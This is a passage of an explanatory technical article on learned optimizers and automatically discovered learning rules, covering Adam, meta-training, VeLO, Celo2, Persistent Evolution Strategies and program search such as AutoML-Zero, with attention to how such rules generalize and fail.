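# Safety of learned optimizers and automatically discovered learning rules

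## Learning rules and the ways they can be found automatically

A learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes in a machine-learning model. The best known, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, are short formulas that people wrote by hand. Since the late 1980s, researchers have also tried to make computers find such rules. Some discovered rules are neural networks that compute the updates for other neural networks, and some are programs assembled by an automated search. Others arise inside a trained model, which then improves at a task while its parameters stay fixed. A flaw in a rule can affect every model it trains, and nobody reasoned through a discovered rule line by line while writing it. The safety question is what people can establish about such a rule before they rely on it.

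### Two hand-designed rules

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written as $\theta$. The loss $f(\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the network does on some data. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving every parameter in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry therefore lowers the loss, provided the step is small enough.

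Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this on a small random batch of data at each step $t$:

$$g_t = \nabla f_t(\theta_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the loss on the current batch and $\alpha$ is the step size, or learning rate. The batch gives a noisy estimate of the true gradient that takes little compute. Only the parameters carry over to the next step.

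Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, also keeps a memory of past gradients:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The term $m_t$ is a running average of recent gradients, so entries that flip sign from batch to batch mostly cancel. The term $v_t$ is a running average of squared gradients and measures how large each entry tends to be. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small early on, and $\hat{m}_t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ are the corrected versions. Dividing $\hat{m}_t$ by the square root of $\hat{v}_t$ gives each parameter its own step length, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Kingma and Ba suggest defaults of 0.001 for the step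 size, 0.9 for the decay rate of the gradient average, 0.999 for the decay rate of the squared-gradient average, and $10^{-8}$ for $\epsilon$.

At Adam's first step, $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$, so every parameter moves by almost exactly $\alpha$ regardless of the size of its gradient, unless the gradient is as tiny as $\epsilon$. Multiplying all gradients by a constant doesn't change the steps, because the constant cancels. Kingma and Ba describe the step as approximately bounded by $\alpha$. The exception they discuss is a parameter whose gradient is zero for a long time and then becomes nonzero. At the default settings, that parameter moves by about $3.2\alpha$.

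### A rule as something to optimize

Both formulas fit one template. A learning rule is an update function $U$ that takes the current parameters, some stored state $s$ and new information from the data, and returns new parameters and new state:

$$(\theta_t, s_t) = U_\varphi(\theta_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, g_t)$$

The symbol $\varphi$ stands for the rule's own settings. SGD has no stored state and one setting, $\alpha$. Adam stores its two averages and a step counter, and has four settings. In both cases people fixed the form of $U$ and left only the settings to tune.

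Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, left the form open as well. They made $U$ a small recurrent neural network, meaning one that carries a memory from step to step. Its weights are $\varphi$ and its memory is $s$. The same network handles every parameter of the model separately, which keeps it small. Finding a good rule then becomes an optimization problem with two levels:

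$$J(\varphi, f) = w_1 f(\theta_1) + w_2 f(\theta_2) + \dots + w_T f(\theta_T), \qquad \min_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim p}\, J(\varphi, f)$$

The expectation is over tasks $f$ drawn from a distribution $p$, where each task is a model to train on some data. The update function above produces each $\theta_t$ from the previous one. Computing the sum for one task means training its model for $T$ steps with the rule $U_\varphi$, which is the inner loop. The outer loop, or meta-training, changes $\varphi$ to improve the results of the inner loops. The score $J$ is the meta-objective, and the weights $w_t$ determine which steps count towards it.

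The choice of weights already makes the outer loop's objective slightly different from what people want. Andrychowicz and colleagues cared about the loss at the end of training, which would mean $w_t = 0$ everywhere except at $t = T$. With those weights, only the last step supplies a training signal for the rule, so they set every weight to 1 and optimized the sum of the losses over all steps.

People also choose the tasks and the training length for meta-training, and the outer loop does not optimize the rule's behaviour outside those conditions. Meta-generalization is how well the rule works on tasks, model sizes or training lengths absent from meta-training, and it should not be assumed. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no algorithm for combinatorial optimization beats random search on average over all problems. A rule does better on some problems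 by specializing in them, which can make it do badly on others.

The outer loop can use gradients, but it can also mutate and select candidates, or ask a language model to write new ones. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish the meta-learned algorithm, which is the rule that is found, from the meta-learning algorithm, which is the method used to find it. The choice of method greatly affects how much compute is needed, since evaluating one candidate takes at least one inner loop. They report that one evolutionary search evaluated 30,000 candidates in a single run, while searches that use language models typically evaluate tens.

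### From 1987 to 2016

Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, dates the idea to his 1987 diploma thesis. The thesis used genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, to evolve better ways of evolving programs. Computers of the time were far too weak for the method to show much. Schmidhuber is arguing for his own priority in this history, though Andrychowicz and colleagues also trace the most general form of the approach to that work.

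Around 1990, Bengio and colleagues learned the coefficients of a simple formula for weight changes. In the same year, Cotter and Conwell showed that a recurrent network can change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Schmidhuber's networks of 1992 and 1993 could modify their own weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues judged that this generality made the networks' learning rules very difficult to train. In 2000, Runarsson and Jonsson replaced Bengio's formula with a neural network. In 2001, Hochreiter and colleagues used gradient descent to train a recurrent network that could learn any quadratic function of two variables from examples.

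The 2016 work scaled this approach up to training small image classifiers, where the learned rule beat SGD, Adam and two other hand-designed rules whose step sizes the researchers had tuned. The researchers used Adam to train the learned rule. Most later work has the same structure, with a hand-written procedure running the outermost loop. Schmidhuber reserves the phrase "true metalearning" for systems that can rewrite their own learning code, which learned optimizers of the 2016 type cannot do.

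### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, unlike the settings described so far, the data depend on the model. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward along with a new state. Its policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less: $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A learning rule that changes the policy also changes which data the agent will see next, so an early mistake can distort all the data the agent learns from later.

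A value function $V(s)$ estimates the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. One could wait and average the returns that actually follow. The alternative is to update the estimate after a single step, as in the simplest of the rules that Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Suppose $V(s) = 2$, the agent receives a reward of 1, and the next state $s'$ has an estimated value of 4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the update is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 2.26. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target is partly based on another estimate, the value of $s'$. Bootstrapping makes learning faster, but it also lets errors in one estimate spread to others.

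People devised value functions to specify what an agent should predict, and bootstrapping to specify how it should learn from the prediction. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) investigated whether a computer could discover alternatives. Discovered rules are usually compared with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a hand-designed rule that penalizes updates for moving the policy too far from the current one.

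### Where a discovered rule can live

A learned optimizer stores its update rule in the weights of a separate network. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, trained one in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks that involved classifying images shrunk to 8×8 pixels. For each parameter of the model being trained, the network takes in features of the parameter and its gradient history and outputs an update. People chose those features, the network's architecture, the tasks and the meta-objective (average loss), and the outer loop chose the weights. Anyone who has the file can copy the rule, freeze it, or feed it invented gradients and compare its output with Adam's. But the weights are unlabelled numbers, so someone can have the file without understanding the rule. Celo2 replaces Adam in standard training code with a one-line change, and reversing that change restores Adam. This stops further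 updates from Celo2 but does not undo the earlier ones.

In reinforcement learning, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) used a network in place of the hand-written equation for an agent's loss.

A rule can also be the text of a program. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched over programs and found an optimizer they named Lion. It mixes the current gradient with a running average of past ones, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every parameter up or down by the same amount. People supplied the building blocks and the hand-written optimizers that the search started from. Lion is short enough to read in a minute and as easy to swap out as Adam. Google has used it in production to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

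Learning is harder to turn off cleanly when the program covers more than the update. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) evolved whole learning algorithms made of three functions: Setup, Predict and Learn. To test a candidate after training, their code calls Predict and no longer calls Learn. Learning may continue anyway, because the functions share one memory and an evolved Predict may write to it. The only way to tell whether anything is still changing is to read the particular program's code.

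The third location is the activations of a trained model, the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) studied small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each input held ten example pairs from a randomly drawn linear function, plus a new point whose value the model had to predict. After training, a one-layer model's predictions matched those of a linear model that had taken one step of gradient descent on the ten examples. The transformer's parameters did not change while it made these predictions. Ordinary training was the outer loop, and running the trained model was the inner loop.

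Nobody selected that rule, which appeared "solely through the pressure to predict correctly", in the researchers' words. They call such models mesa-optimizers, a term that raises the separate question of whether a model has an objective of its own. Researchers can also aim for a rule of this kind. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning (2019)* used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network on many problems so that it would implement a learning algorithm.

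In both cases, the weights that hold the rule also hold everything else the model can do, so there is no separate file to examine. To get around this, von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand which weights would perform a gradient step, then checked that training had found equivalent ones. They expect the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, which is any improvement that comes from material in a model's input. Freezing the weights doesn't stop in-context learning, because they are already frozen when it happens. An operator can withhold the examples or clear the input, but cannot delete the ability without affecting the rest of the model.

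### Four questions for any discovered rule

These differences affect how hard it is to find out how a rule generalizes, how it fails, and whether people can read it and check it before use.

Evidence on how well learned optimizers generalize is changing quickly. In July, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that learned optimizers often cannot compete with hand-designed ones, and attributed this to meta-training on inner loops that are too short. In October, *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reported that a rule meta-trained only on 160-step classification tasks beat Adam on a small language model. The rule also trained a model of 85.1 million parameters, about 10,000 times the size of any in its meta-training. Optimizers discovered as programs must also generalize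 beyond the tasks used to find them, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, calls for especially careful validation across model sizes when the search used small stand-in tasks.

A learning rule can fail obviously, as when the loss rises sharply and training collapses, but it can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. A meta-objective of average training loss doesn't measure accuracy on new data or how the trained model behaves, so a rule can score well and still produce models that generalize poorly or behave in unwanted ways.

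Learning rules written as programs are easier to read than optimizers made of learned coefficients or networks, as Real and colleagues argued. This advantage may be smallest for rules with a memory or many inputs, where it would help most. When Goldie and colleagues translated learned reinforcement learning rules into formulas, their method scaled badly to such rules.

Adam's formula guarantees in advance that one step can move a parameter only so far, whatever the gradients, but its original convergence analysis covers only convex problems, and training a neural network is not one. A learned optimizer can be built with a similar limit on step size. Celo2 rescales its network's output to a fixed overall size before multiplying by the user's step size, so unusual weights in that network could send an update in a bad direction but could not make it enormous. A learning rule inside a model's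 activations has no obvious place for such a limit.

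## Neural networks that train other neural networks

Researchers meta-train learned optimizers on tasks that need little compute, and people then use them to train models that can be a million times larger. How well the optimizers work on these larger models depends mostly on how much of the update the optimizer's neural network controls and how long the training runs were during meta-training.

### One update of Celo2

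Take one weight matrix $W$ of a model in training, for which backpropagation has just produced a gradient. Celo2, which Moudgil and colleagues released in February 2026, turns the gradient into an update in five steps:

1. It refreshes its running averages. Three of these average the gradient, with memories of roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Another averages the squared gradient, as Adam's $v_t$ does, and a few more track the mean squared gradient of each row and column of $W$.
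2. For each entry of $W$, it lists the entry's value, its gradient, the averages and some ratios between them. It rescales each of these features so that its root mean square (RMS) over the matrix is 1. A model whose gradients are all 50 times larger therefore produces almost the same features.
3. A network with two hidden layers of eight units takes in the features of one entry and outputs one number. The same network handles every entry.
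4. These numbers form a matrix $D$ with the shape of $W$, which Celo2 orthogonalizes.
5. It divides the result by its RMS and multiplies it by a step size $\eta_t$ that the user has chosen.

In symbols, with $\lambda$ for an optional weight decay that pulls parameters towards zero:

$$\tilde D = \mathrm{orth}(D), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t\,\frac{\tilde D}{\mathrm{RMS}(\tilde D)} - \eta_t \lambda W_t$$

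Orthogonalization comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimizer of 2024. Any matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Orthogonalizing the matrix makes the strengths roughly equal, so that directions with little weight in $D$ get about as large a step as the dominant ones. Celo2 first shrinks $D$ to a matrix $X$ of norm 1, then applies the following replacement five times:

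$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

A direction with strength 0.1 goes to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.1.

The last two steps fix the overall size of the update and nearly fix the relative strengths of its directions, whatever the network outputs. The network controls which directions the update contains. The user sets the step size and its schedule, typically a short warm-up followed by a slow decay to zero. In the language-model experiments, a model "trained with Celo2" is partly trained with a hand-designed rule, because AdamW updates its embeddings and one-dimensional parameters such as biases. AdamW is the common variant of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step.

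### VeLO's built-in schedule

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) leaves far more to learned weights. It also applies a tiny network to every parameter, but a second, larger network generates the tiny network's weights. The larger network is recurrent, has 512 hidden units, and runs once per weight matrix at every step. Its inputs include summary statistics of the matrix, the current training loss and the fraction of the run completed. VeLO's update rule can therefore differ between layers and change during training.

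VeLO does not require the user to choose a step size. The user supplies the planned number of training steps, and VeLO uses it to compute the fraction completed. When Metz and colleagues measured its update sizes, they found signs of a warm-up and a decay that nobody had programmed. Step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between the weight matrices of a single model, a range that none of the hand-designed optimizers they examined would produce.

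For a parameter $w$ in matrix $W$, the update has the form

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha_W \lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

The networks output the direction $d$, the magnitude $m$ and the matrix's own step size $\alpha_W$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.001 and keep early steps small. Unlike in Celo2, no later operation rescales the result to a fixed size.

VeLO's meta-objective was the loss at the end of training. Metz and colleagues found that this gave lower final losses than the usual meta-objective, the average loss over the run. However, the training loss can plateau partway through, or even rise, before it drops sharply near the end, so a rising loss isn't a clear sign of trouble in a VeLO run.

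### Meta-training with a single weight

The simplest learned optimizer has one weight, the step size $\alpha$ of plain gradient descent. Suppose that meta-training uses two equally likely tasks, the losses $ax^2/2$ with $a=1$ and $a=2$. The number $a$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient $ax$ grows with distance from the minimum at zero. One step moves $x_0$ to $(1-\alpha a)x_0$, so the average loss after one step is

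$$J(\alpha) = \frac{x_0^2}{4}\left[(1-\alpha)^2 + 2(1-2\alpha)^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $18\alpha = 10$, so $\alpha = 5/9$. This step size works well for the two tasks. After one step, 20% of the loss remains on the task with $a=1$ and about 1% on the other.

On a new task, each step multiplies $x$ by $1 - 5a/9$. Training diverges when $a$ is above 3.6, because this factor is then below $-1$. At $a=4$ the factor is $-11/9$, so $x$ jumps back and forth across the minimum, landing further away each time, and ten steps multiply the loss by about 55. This divergence could not be predicted from the results on the two meta-training tasks.

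Someone who knows that the curvature never exceeds some bound $L$ can use $\alpha = 1/L$ instead. The factor $1 - a/L$ then lies between 0 and 1 for every positive $a$ up to $L$, so the loss never rises. With $L=2$, the step size is 1/2, and the average loss on the two tasks is 12.5% higher than with 5/9. With $L=4$, the step size is 1/4, which leaves 56% of the loss on the task with $a=1$. The safer choice is slower, and a step size of 1/2 still diverges above $a=4$. The advantage of using $1/L$ is that people can check the condition $a \le L$ on a new task before training starts.

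The limit of 3.6 is easy to work out afterwards for a rule with one weight, but no comparable formula is known for a network with hundreds of weights and a memory. This is one reason for safeguards that fall back on a trusted step.

Celo2's normalization avoids this failure. An update of fixed size $\eta$ moves $x$ towards the minimum by $\eta$ regardless of the curvature, provided the network outputs the correct sign. Near the minimum, $x$ bounces within a distance $\eta$, and shrinking $\eta$ over time removes the bouncing. The user still has to choose $\eta$ well, but a bad choice on this loss wastes time or leaves $x$ bouncing instead of sending it to infinity.

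### Why long unrolls are hard to learn from

Real meta-training judges a rule over hundreds or thousands of steps. The obvious method is to backpropagate through the whole run, as one would through a very deep network. In the one-weight example, the derivative of the final position with respect to the step size is

$$\frac{dx_T}{d\alpha} = -aT(1-\alpha a)^{T-1}x_0$$

After 100 steps with $\alpha = 5/9$, its size is about $1.7\times10^{11}$ times $x_0$ when $a=4$ and practically zero when $a=2$. Each step contributes another factor, so the product tends to explode or vanish.

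Learned rules are harder to train when they are neural networks. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) describes meta-objectives with near-discontinuities and chaotic structure, where a tiny change in the rule's weights greatly changes the course of the inner loop. Even an exact gradient at one point on such a surface is a poor guide to how the weights should be updated.

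A common remedy is to blur the surface. Evolution strategies add random noise $\epsilon$ to the rule's weights $\varphi$, run the inner loop with the altered weights, and see what loss results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i\, L(\varphi+\epsilon_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of noisy copies and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Averaging over many copies estimates the gradient of the blurred meta-objective without differentiating through the training run. In practice, the copies come in pairs with opposite noise, which greatly reduces the variance of the estimate. Metz and colleagues trained VeLO this way on complete runs, so each copy had to finish training a model before it could contribute to the estimate.

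Cutting the run into short segments, or truncated unrolls, and updating the rule after each one takes far less compute, but it also changes what the rule learns. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that meta-objectives over short runs strongly favour small step sizes. Even with runs of 100 steps, the resulting learning rates were too small by multiple orders of magnitude.

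They analysed the effect on a noisy quadratic loss, and two parameters are enough to show it. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in a steep parameter and 0.01 in a shallow one. The steep parameter is already at its best value, but its gradient carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shallow parameter has no noise and is 10 units from its best value. The shared step size that minimizes the expected loss after one step is about 0.01, because a larger one adds more loss through noise in the steep parameter than it removes by moving the shallow one. The best constant step size for minimizing the loss after 1,000 steps is about 0.175. Over those 1,000 steps, the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.41 with a step size of 0.01, and to about 0.06 with a step size of 0.175.

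### Persistent Evolution Strategies

The method of Vicol and colleagues keeps the short segments but removes the bias caused by truncation. This bias arises because ordinary truncated evolution strategies draw new noise for every segment and start all the copies from the same model. If noise in the first segment raises the step size and the benefit appears only in the third, these methods can't use the third segment's loss to credit the earlier change.

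In Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES), each copy keeps its own partly trained model from one segment to the next, along with a running total of all the noise it has received:

$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_k^{(i)} L_k^{(i)}, \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \epsilon_1^{(i)} + \dots + \epsilon_k^{(i)}$$

The loss in segment $k$ depends on the noise in every segment up to $k$, so Persistent Evolution Strategies (PES) multiplies it by the sum of that noise. Vicol and colleagues proved that the segment estimates add up to an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed objective for the full run. In a toy problem where short unrolls give a gradient with the wrong sign, ordinary backpropagation failed with segments of 1 or 10 steps, while PES did about as well as an exact method. They also meta-trained a learned optimizer on 1,000-step runs cut into segments of 4 steps. PES reached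 lower losses than truncated evolution strategies, and its results varied less between random starts.

The proof assumes that the rule stays fixed during the run. In practice, the rule changes after every segment, so a copy's model was trained partly by older versions of it. The resulting error is small if the changes are small. The estimates can also become noisier as the number of segments grows.

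PES is unbiased only for the run length the researchers chose. Moudgil and colleagues used it to train Celo2 with 50-step segments in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, so the rule's behaviour at step 50,000 has to be tested experimentally.

### VeLO outside its meta-training range

VeLO's meta-training took about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips), running for around four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 chips. VeLO beat Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small tasks in a benchmark. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat a more flexible Adam variant on over 85% of the tasks, although Metz and colleagues had tried 1,000 settings of that variant per task.

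These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training. Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO well outside that range and reported its failures in detail. VeLO did worse than tuned baselines on models with more than about 500 million parameters (Moudgil and colleagues put the limit at 600 million). When it was used on a language model with 8 billion parameters, training was unstable and the model ended up worse than one trained by an untuned hand-designed optimizer with a quarter of the batch size. Few of the meta-training tasks had used models even 5% of the size at which VeLO began to fall behind.

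VeLO was meta-trained on runs of at most 200,000 steps, and on a model that predicts properties of materials, runs of that length or more gave worse results than shorter ones. Its meta-training runs also all started from random parameters. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO to continue training a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss spiked immediately. This is a serious limitation for fine-tuning, which always starts from a trained model.

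Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four standard workloads against five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss on one workload, a model that classifies molecules. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, VeLO's training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam, although VeLO had the lowest validation loss of the six optimizers.

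They also disputed that VeLO has no settings to tune. They set its planned number of steps to match either 100% or 75% of the time budget. On advertising data, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the 75% figure, and on the molecule task only with the 100% figure. They tested only four workloads, and Metz and colleagues had found VeLO equal to or better than tuned Adam on five of six tasks from an early version of the same benchmark. But the step count matters whichever optimizers VeLO is compared with, and the right value differs between tasks.

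### Correcting for width

A model's width is the number of units in its layers. In a wider layer, each unit sums more inputs, so the same change to every weight can have a larger effect on the output. *μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts a scaling scheme, the maximal update parametrization, to learned optimizers. The adapted scheme divides the update to each hidden-layer matrix by the number of inputs to that layer and adjusts the initial weights and the output layer to match. It doesn't require changing the network inside the optimizer.

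In one study, researchers meta-trained scaled and unscaled versions of two optimizer designs, one of them VeLO's, on small image classifiers with widths up to 1,024, in runs of 1,000 steps. On wider versions of the meta-training task, the simpler unscaled optimizer diverged above a width of 2,048, while the scaled one reached lower losses as width increased. Across five kinds of task at the largest widths, the two scaled optimizers ranked 1.6 and 2.0 on average among the six optimizers compared after 5,000 steps, and the unscaled ones came last at 5.2 and 5.8.

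The theory behind the scaling covers only width, but the scaled optimizers also did better on deeper models and in longer runs. When Thérien and colleagues increased the depth from 3 layers to 16, one unscaled optimizer diverged immediately on the simplest kind of network, and the other diverged on transformers. In runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training length, the scaled optimizers kept lowering the loss, while the unscaled ones stalled, became unstable or diverged after 8,000 steps, depending on the task. Thérien and colleagues suspect that more stable activations explain the difference.

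### Cheap meta-training and long runs

Celo2, which was meta-trained for 4.5 GPU-hours, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model without instability, and Moudgil and colleagues report that it outperformed tuned AdamW and VeLO. On ImageNet, it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps. It also roughly matched AdamW on three Atari games with PPO, while VeLO stagnated at much lower scores.

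The step size had to be tuned for each model, and the best value fell from 0.000464 at 30 million parameters to 0.00002 at 1.3 billion, a factor of 23. Moudgil and colleagues describe the 1.3-billion-parameter result as purely out of distribution, which is true of the network's weights because they were trained on classifying tiny images. But they compared design choices, such as the network's size, on the 30-million-parameter language model.

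Published settings for learned optimizers don't carry over reliably to new tasks. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* includes a test on 12 small language, vision and graph tasks. Celo2, with its recommended settings, did 6% worse on average than Adam with fixed default settings, while VeLO did 4.5% better than Adam. On the vision and graph tasks, Celo2 used a constant step size of 0.001, the top of the range that Moudgil and colleagues had searched. They had seen instability there, so the result may reflect the step size more than the learned update.

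In July 2026, Huang and colleagues addressed the shortage of long runs with a method called ELO. If every inner loop starts with a new random model, the rule is trained mostly on early steps, long after it handles them well. ELO saves the model from the point of lowest loss in each run, just before progress stops or reverses, and the next run resumes from that model four times out of five. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but a chain of resumed runs can last tens of thousands.

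On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because a rule that can't yet handle easy steps produces erratic results on hard ones. Huang and colleagues therefore had the rule imitate AdamW or Muon at first, then phased out the imitation. Meta-training took less than seven hours on one H100 GPU. The ELO version of Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it improved on the original Celo2, but Muon performed best.

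The two wins deserve less weight because Huang and colleagues used results on the 30-million-parameter model to choose which hand-designed rule to imitate, and results on the 124-million-parameter model to choose the resume probability. On an image task that needed less compute, a resume probability of 0.1 had worked better than the 0.8 they chose. They acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well between model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

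The history-recombination rule of October 2026 had the shortest inner loops, at 160 steps. It stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time. For each small group of parameters, a network outputs non-negative weights for mixing these averages and an overall scale between 0 and 2. Runs of 250,000 updates stayed stable. On a small masked-word model, the rule reached a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.74 for Adam with default settings. On a small next-word model, both reached 4.185. In both runs, Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer.

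The test on a larger model, BERT-Base (109.5 million parameters), is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither the rule nor Adam seems to have trained the model properly. They tied at a loss of 7.410, while the small masked-word model (4.4 million parameters) got below 4 on the same kind of data. Adam's default step size of 0.001, with no warm-up or decay, may have been too large for BERT-Base.

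### How much of the gain is learned

Most of these improvements go back to human design for part of the update. Celo2 took its orthogonalization from Muon, and its normalization and user-chosen step size from ordinary practice. μLO's scaling came from a theory developed for hand-designed optimizers, and ELO begins by copying a hand-designed optimizer.

The best test of this is a comparison in which only the learned part differs. Moudgil and colleagues compared a variant of Celo2 with a version of Muon that used the same orthogonalization, normalization and treatment of other parameters. Muon orthogonalizes a running average of gradients, while Celo2 orthogonalizes its network's output. On a 124-million-parameter language model, the variant was ahead for most of the run, but its final validation loss was 3.3559, against 3.3564 for Muon. By the end, the network had added almost nothing over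 a plain average. Standard Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.368.

Their other experiments don't fit the conclusion as neatly. They started from a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization and changed one choice at a time, measuring validation loss on the 30-million-parameter language model:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Default | 3.812 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
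| Network also outputs a magnitude for each parameter | 3.900 |
| Squared-gradient average with decay 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 3.893 |
| Four hidden units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
| No task augmentation in meta-training | 4.417 |

Normalization helped, and so did removing the network's control over the update's magnitude. But task augmentation, which multiplies each task's starting parameters by a random factor, helped four times as much as normalization. It widens the range of situations in meta-training without adding any structure to the update.

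ELO's results also show how much meta-training matters. An older learned optimizer without orthogonalization or normalized output reached 32% accuracy when it trained a vision transformer on ImageNet. An optimizer with the same kind of network as the older one, but with ELO's meta-training, reached 75%, slightly above AdamW's 74%. Part of that gain came from imitating AdamW, so human design influenced the optimizer through its training signal instead of its formula.

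The structure of the history-recombination rule was not enough on its own to prevent divergence. When its designers fixed the overall scale at 1 on a vision transformer and replaced the learned mixing weights with equal ones, all three runs diverged, while all three with learned weights finished.

Hand-designed structure probably explains most of the new stability on large models, since the clearest fixes for divergence were width scaling and fixed-size updates. It does not explain all of the gain over earlier learned optimizers. The learned part has so far added little compared with Muon, the strongest hand-designed rule in these tests, and has not yet led to better results than Muon at 1.3 billion parameters.

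### The same failures with AdamW

Hand-designed optimizers also diverge, stall and depend on their settings. In Moudgil and colleagues' experiments, the best AdamW step size was about 100 times smaller for the 1.3-billion-parameter model than for the 30-million-parameter model, a larger change than Celo2 needed. Thérien and colleagues found that in very wide networks without their scaling, activations blew up immediately under Adam and noticeably later under the learned optimizers.

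Their results also include something close to a badly tuned AdamW, because they chose its settings from more than 500 combinations at a width of 1,024 and kept them for much wider models. At the largest widths, AdamW's average rank was 3.8 out of six, behind the scaled learned optimizers but clearly ahead of the unscaled ones, which were being used outside their range.

Like VeLO, AdamW usually needs the planned number of steps in advance, because its step size is scheduled to decay to zero at the end of training. But when an AdamW run goes wrong, people can lower the step size or lengthen the warm-up, and they know roughly what each change will do. VeLO has no step size to lower, so when many of its language-model runs diverged, Metz and colleagues had to trace the problem to steadily growing activations. They fixed it by adding weight decay, which gave VeLO a setting to tune.

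Metz and colleagues also compared four ways of continuing a finished VeLO training run on 620 tasks. The obvious one, training past the planned number of steps, gave the worst final loss in 52% of cases. Giving VeLO the new total number of steps worked much better. A user could hardly have predicted the size of that difference from VeLO's weights, which researchers can so far only partly interpret.

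Switching to a learned optimizer can require changing other training settings. Huang and colleagues found that learned optimizers overfitted on ImageNet with the data augmentation that suited AdamW, and needed stronger random distortions of the images to reach their best accuracy. Someone who replaces AdamW and changes nothing else in the training code could get a worse model even though the training loss looks fine.

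The main practical argument for learned optimizers is the compute required to tune AdamW. In the original tests of the history-recombination rule, a learned optimizer, tuning AdamW for a small vision transformer took 17 runs and 7.5 GPU-hours, more than eight times the compute used to meta-train the rule. The tuned AdamW reached 33.5% test accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the learned rule and 25.4% for Adam with default settings.

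## Searching for learning algorithms written as programs

A program search produces source code. People can read the rule it finds, delete a line and run it again, but they can't always tell what a line is for. A richer search language can express more kinds of rule, but a reviewer can establish less about a given rule from the language alone, because fewer facts hold for every program written in that language.

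### Evolution from empty programs

AutoML-Zero assumes almost nothing about how learning works. Its programs operate on a small memory of numbers, vectors and matrices, with 65 operations that Real and colleagues took from high-school mathematics. The list has no derivatives, so a program that uses gradients has to compute them from simpler steps. To score a program, the system does the following:

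1. It runs Setup once, which can fill in starting weights and constants.
2. It goes through the training examples one at a time, running Predict on the input and then Learn, which also sees the correct answer.
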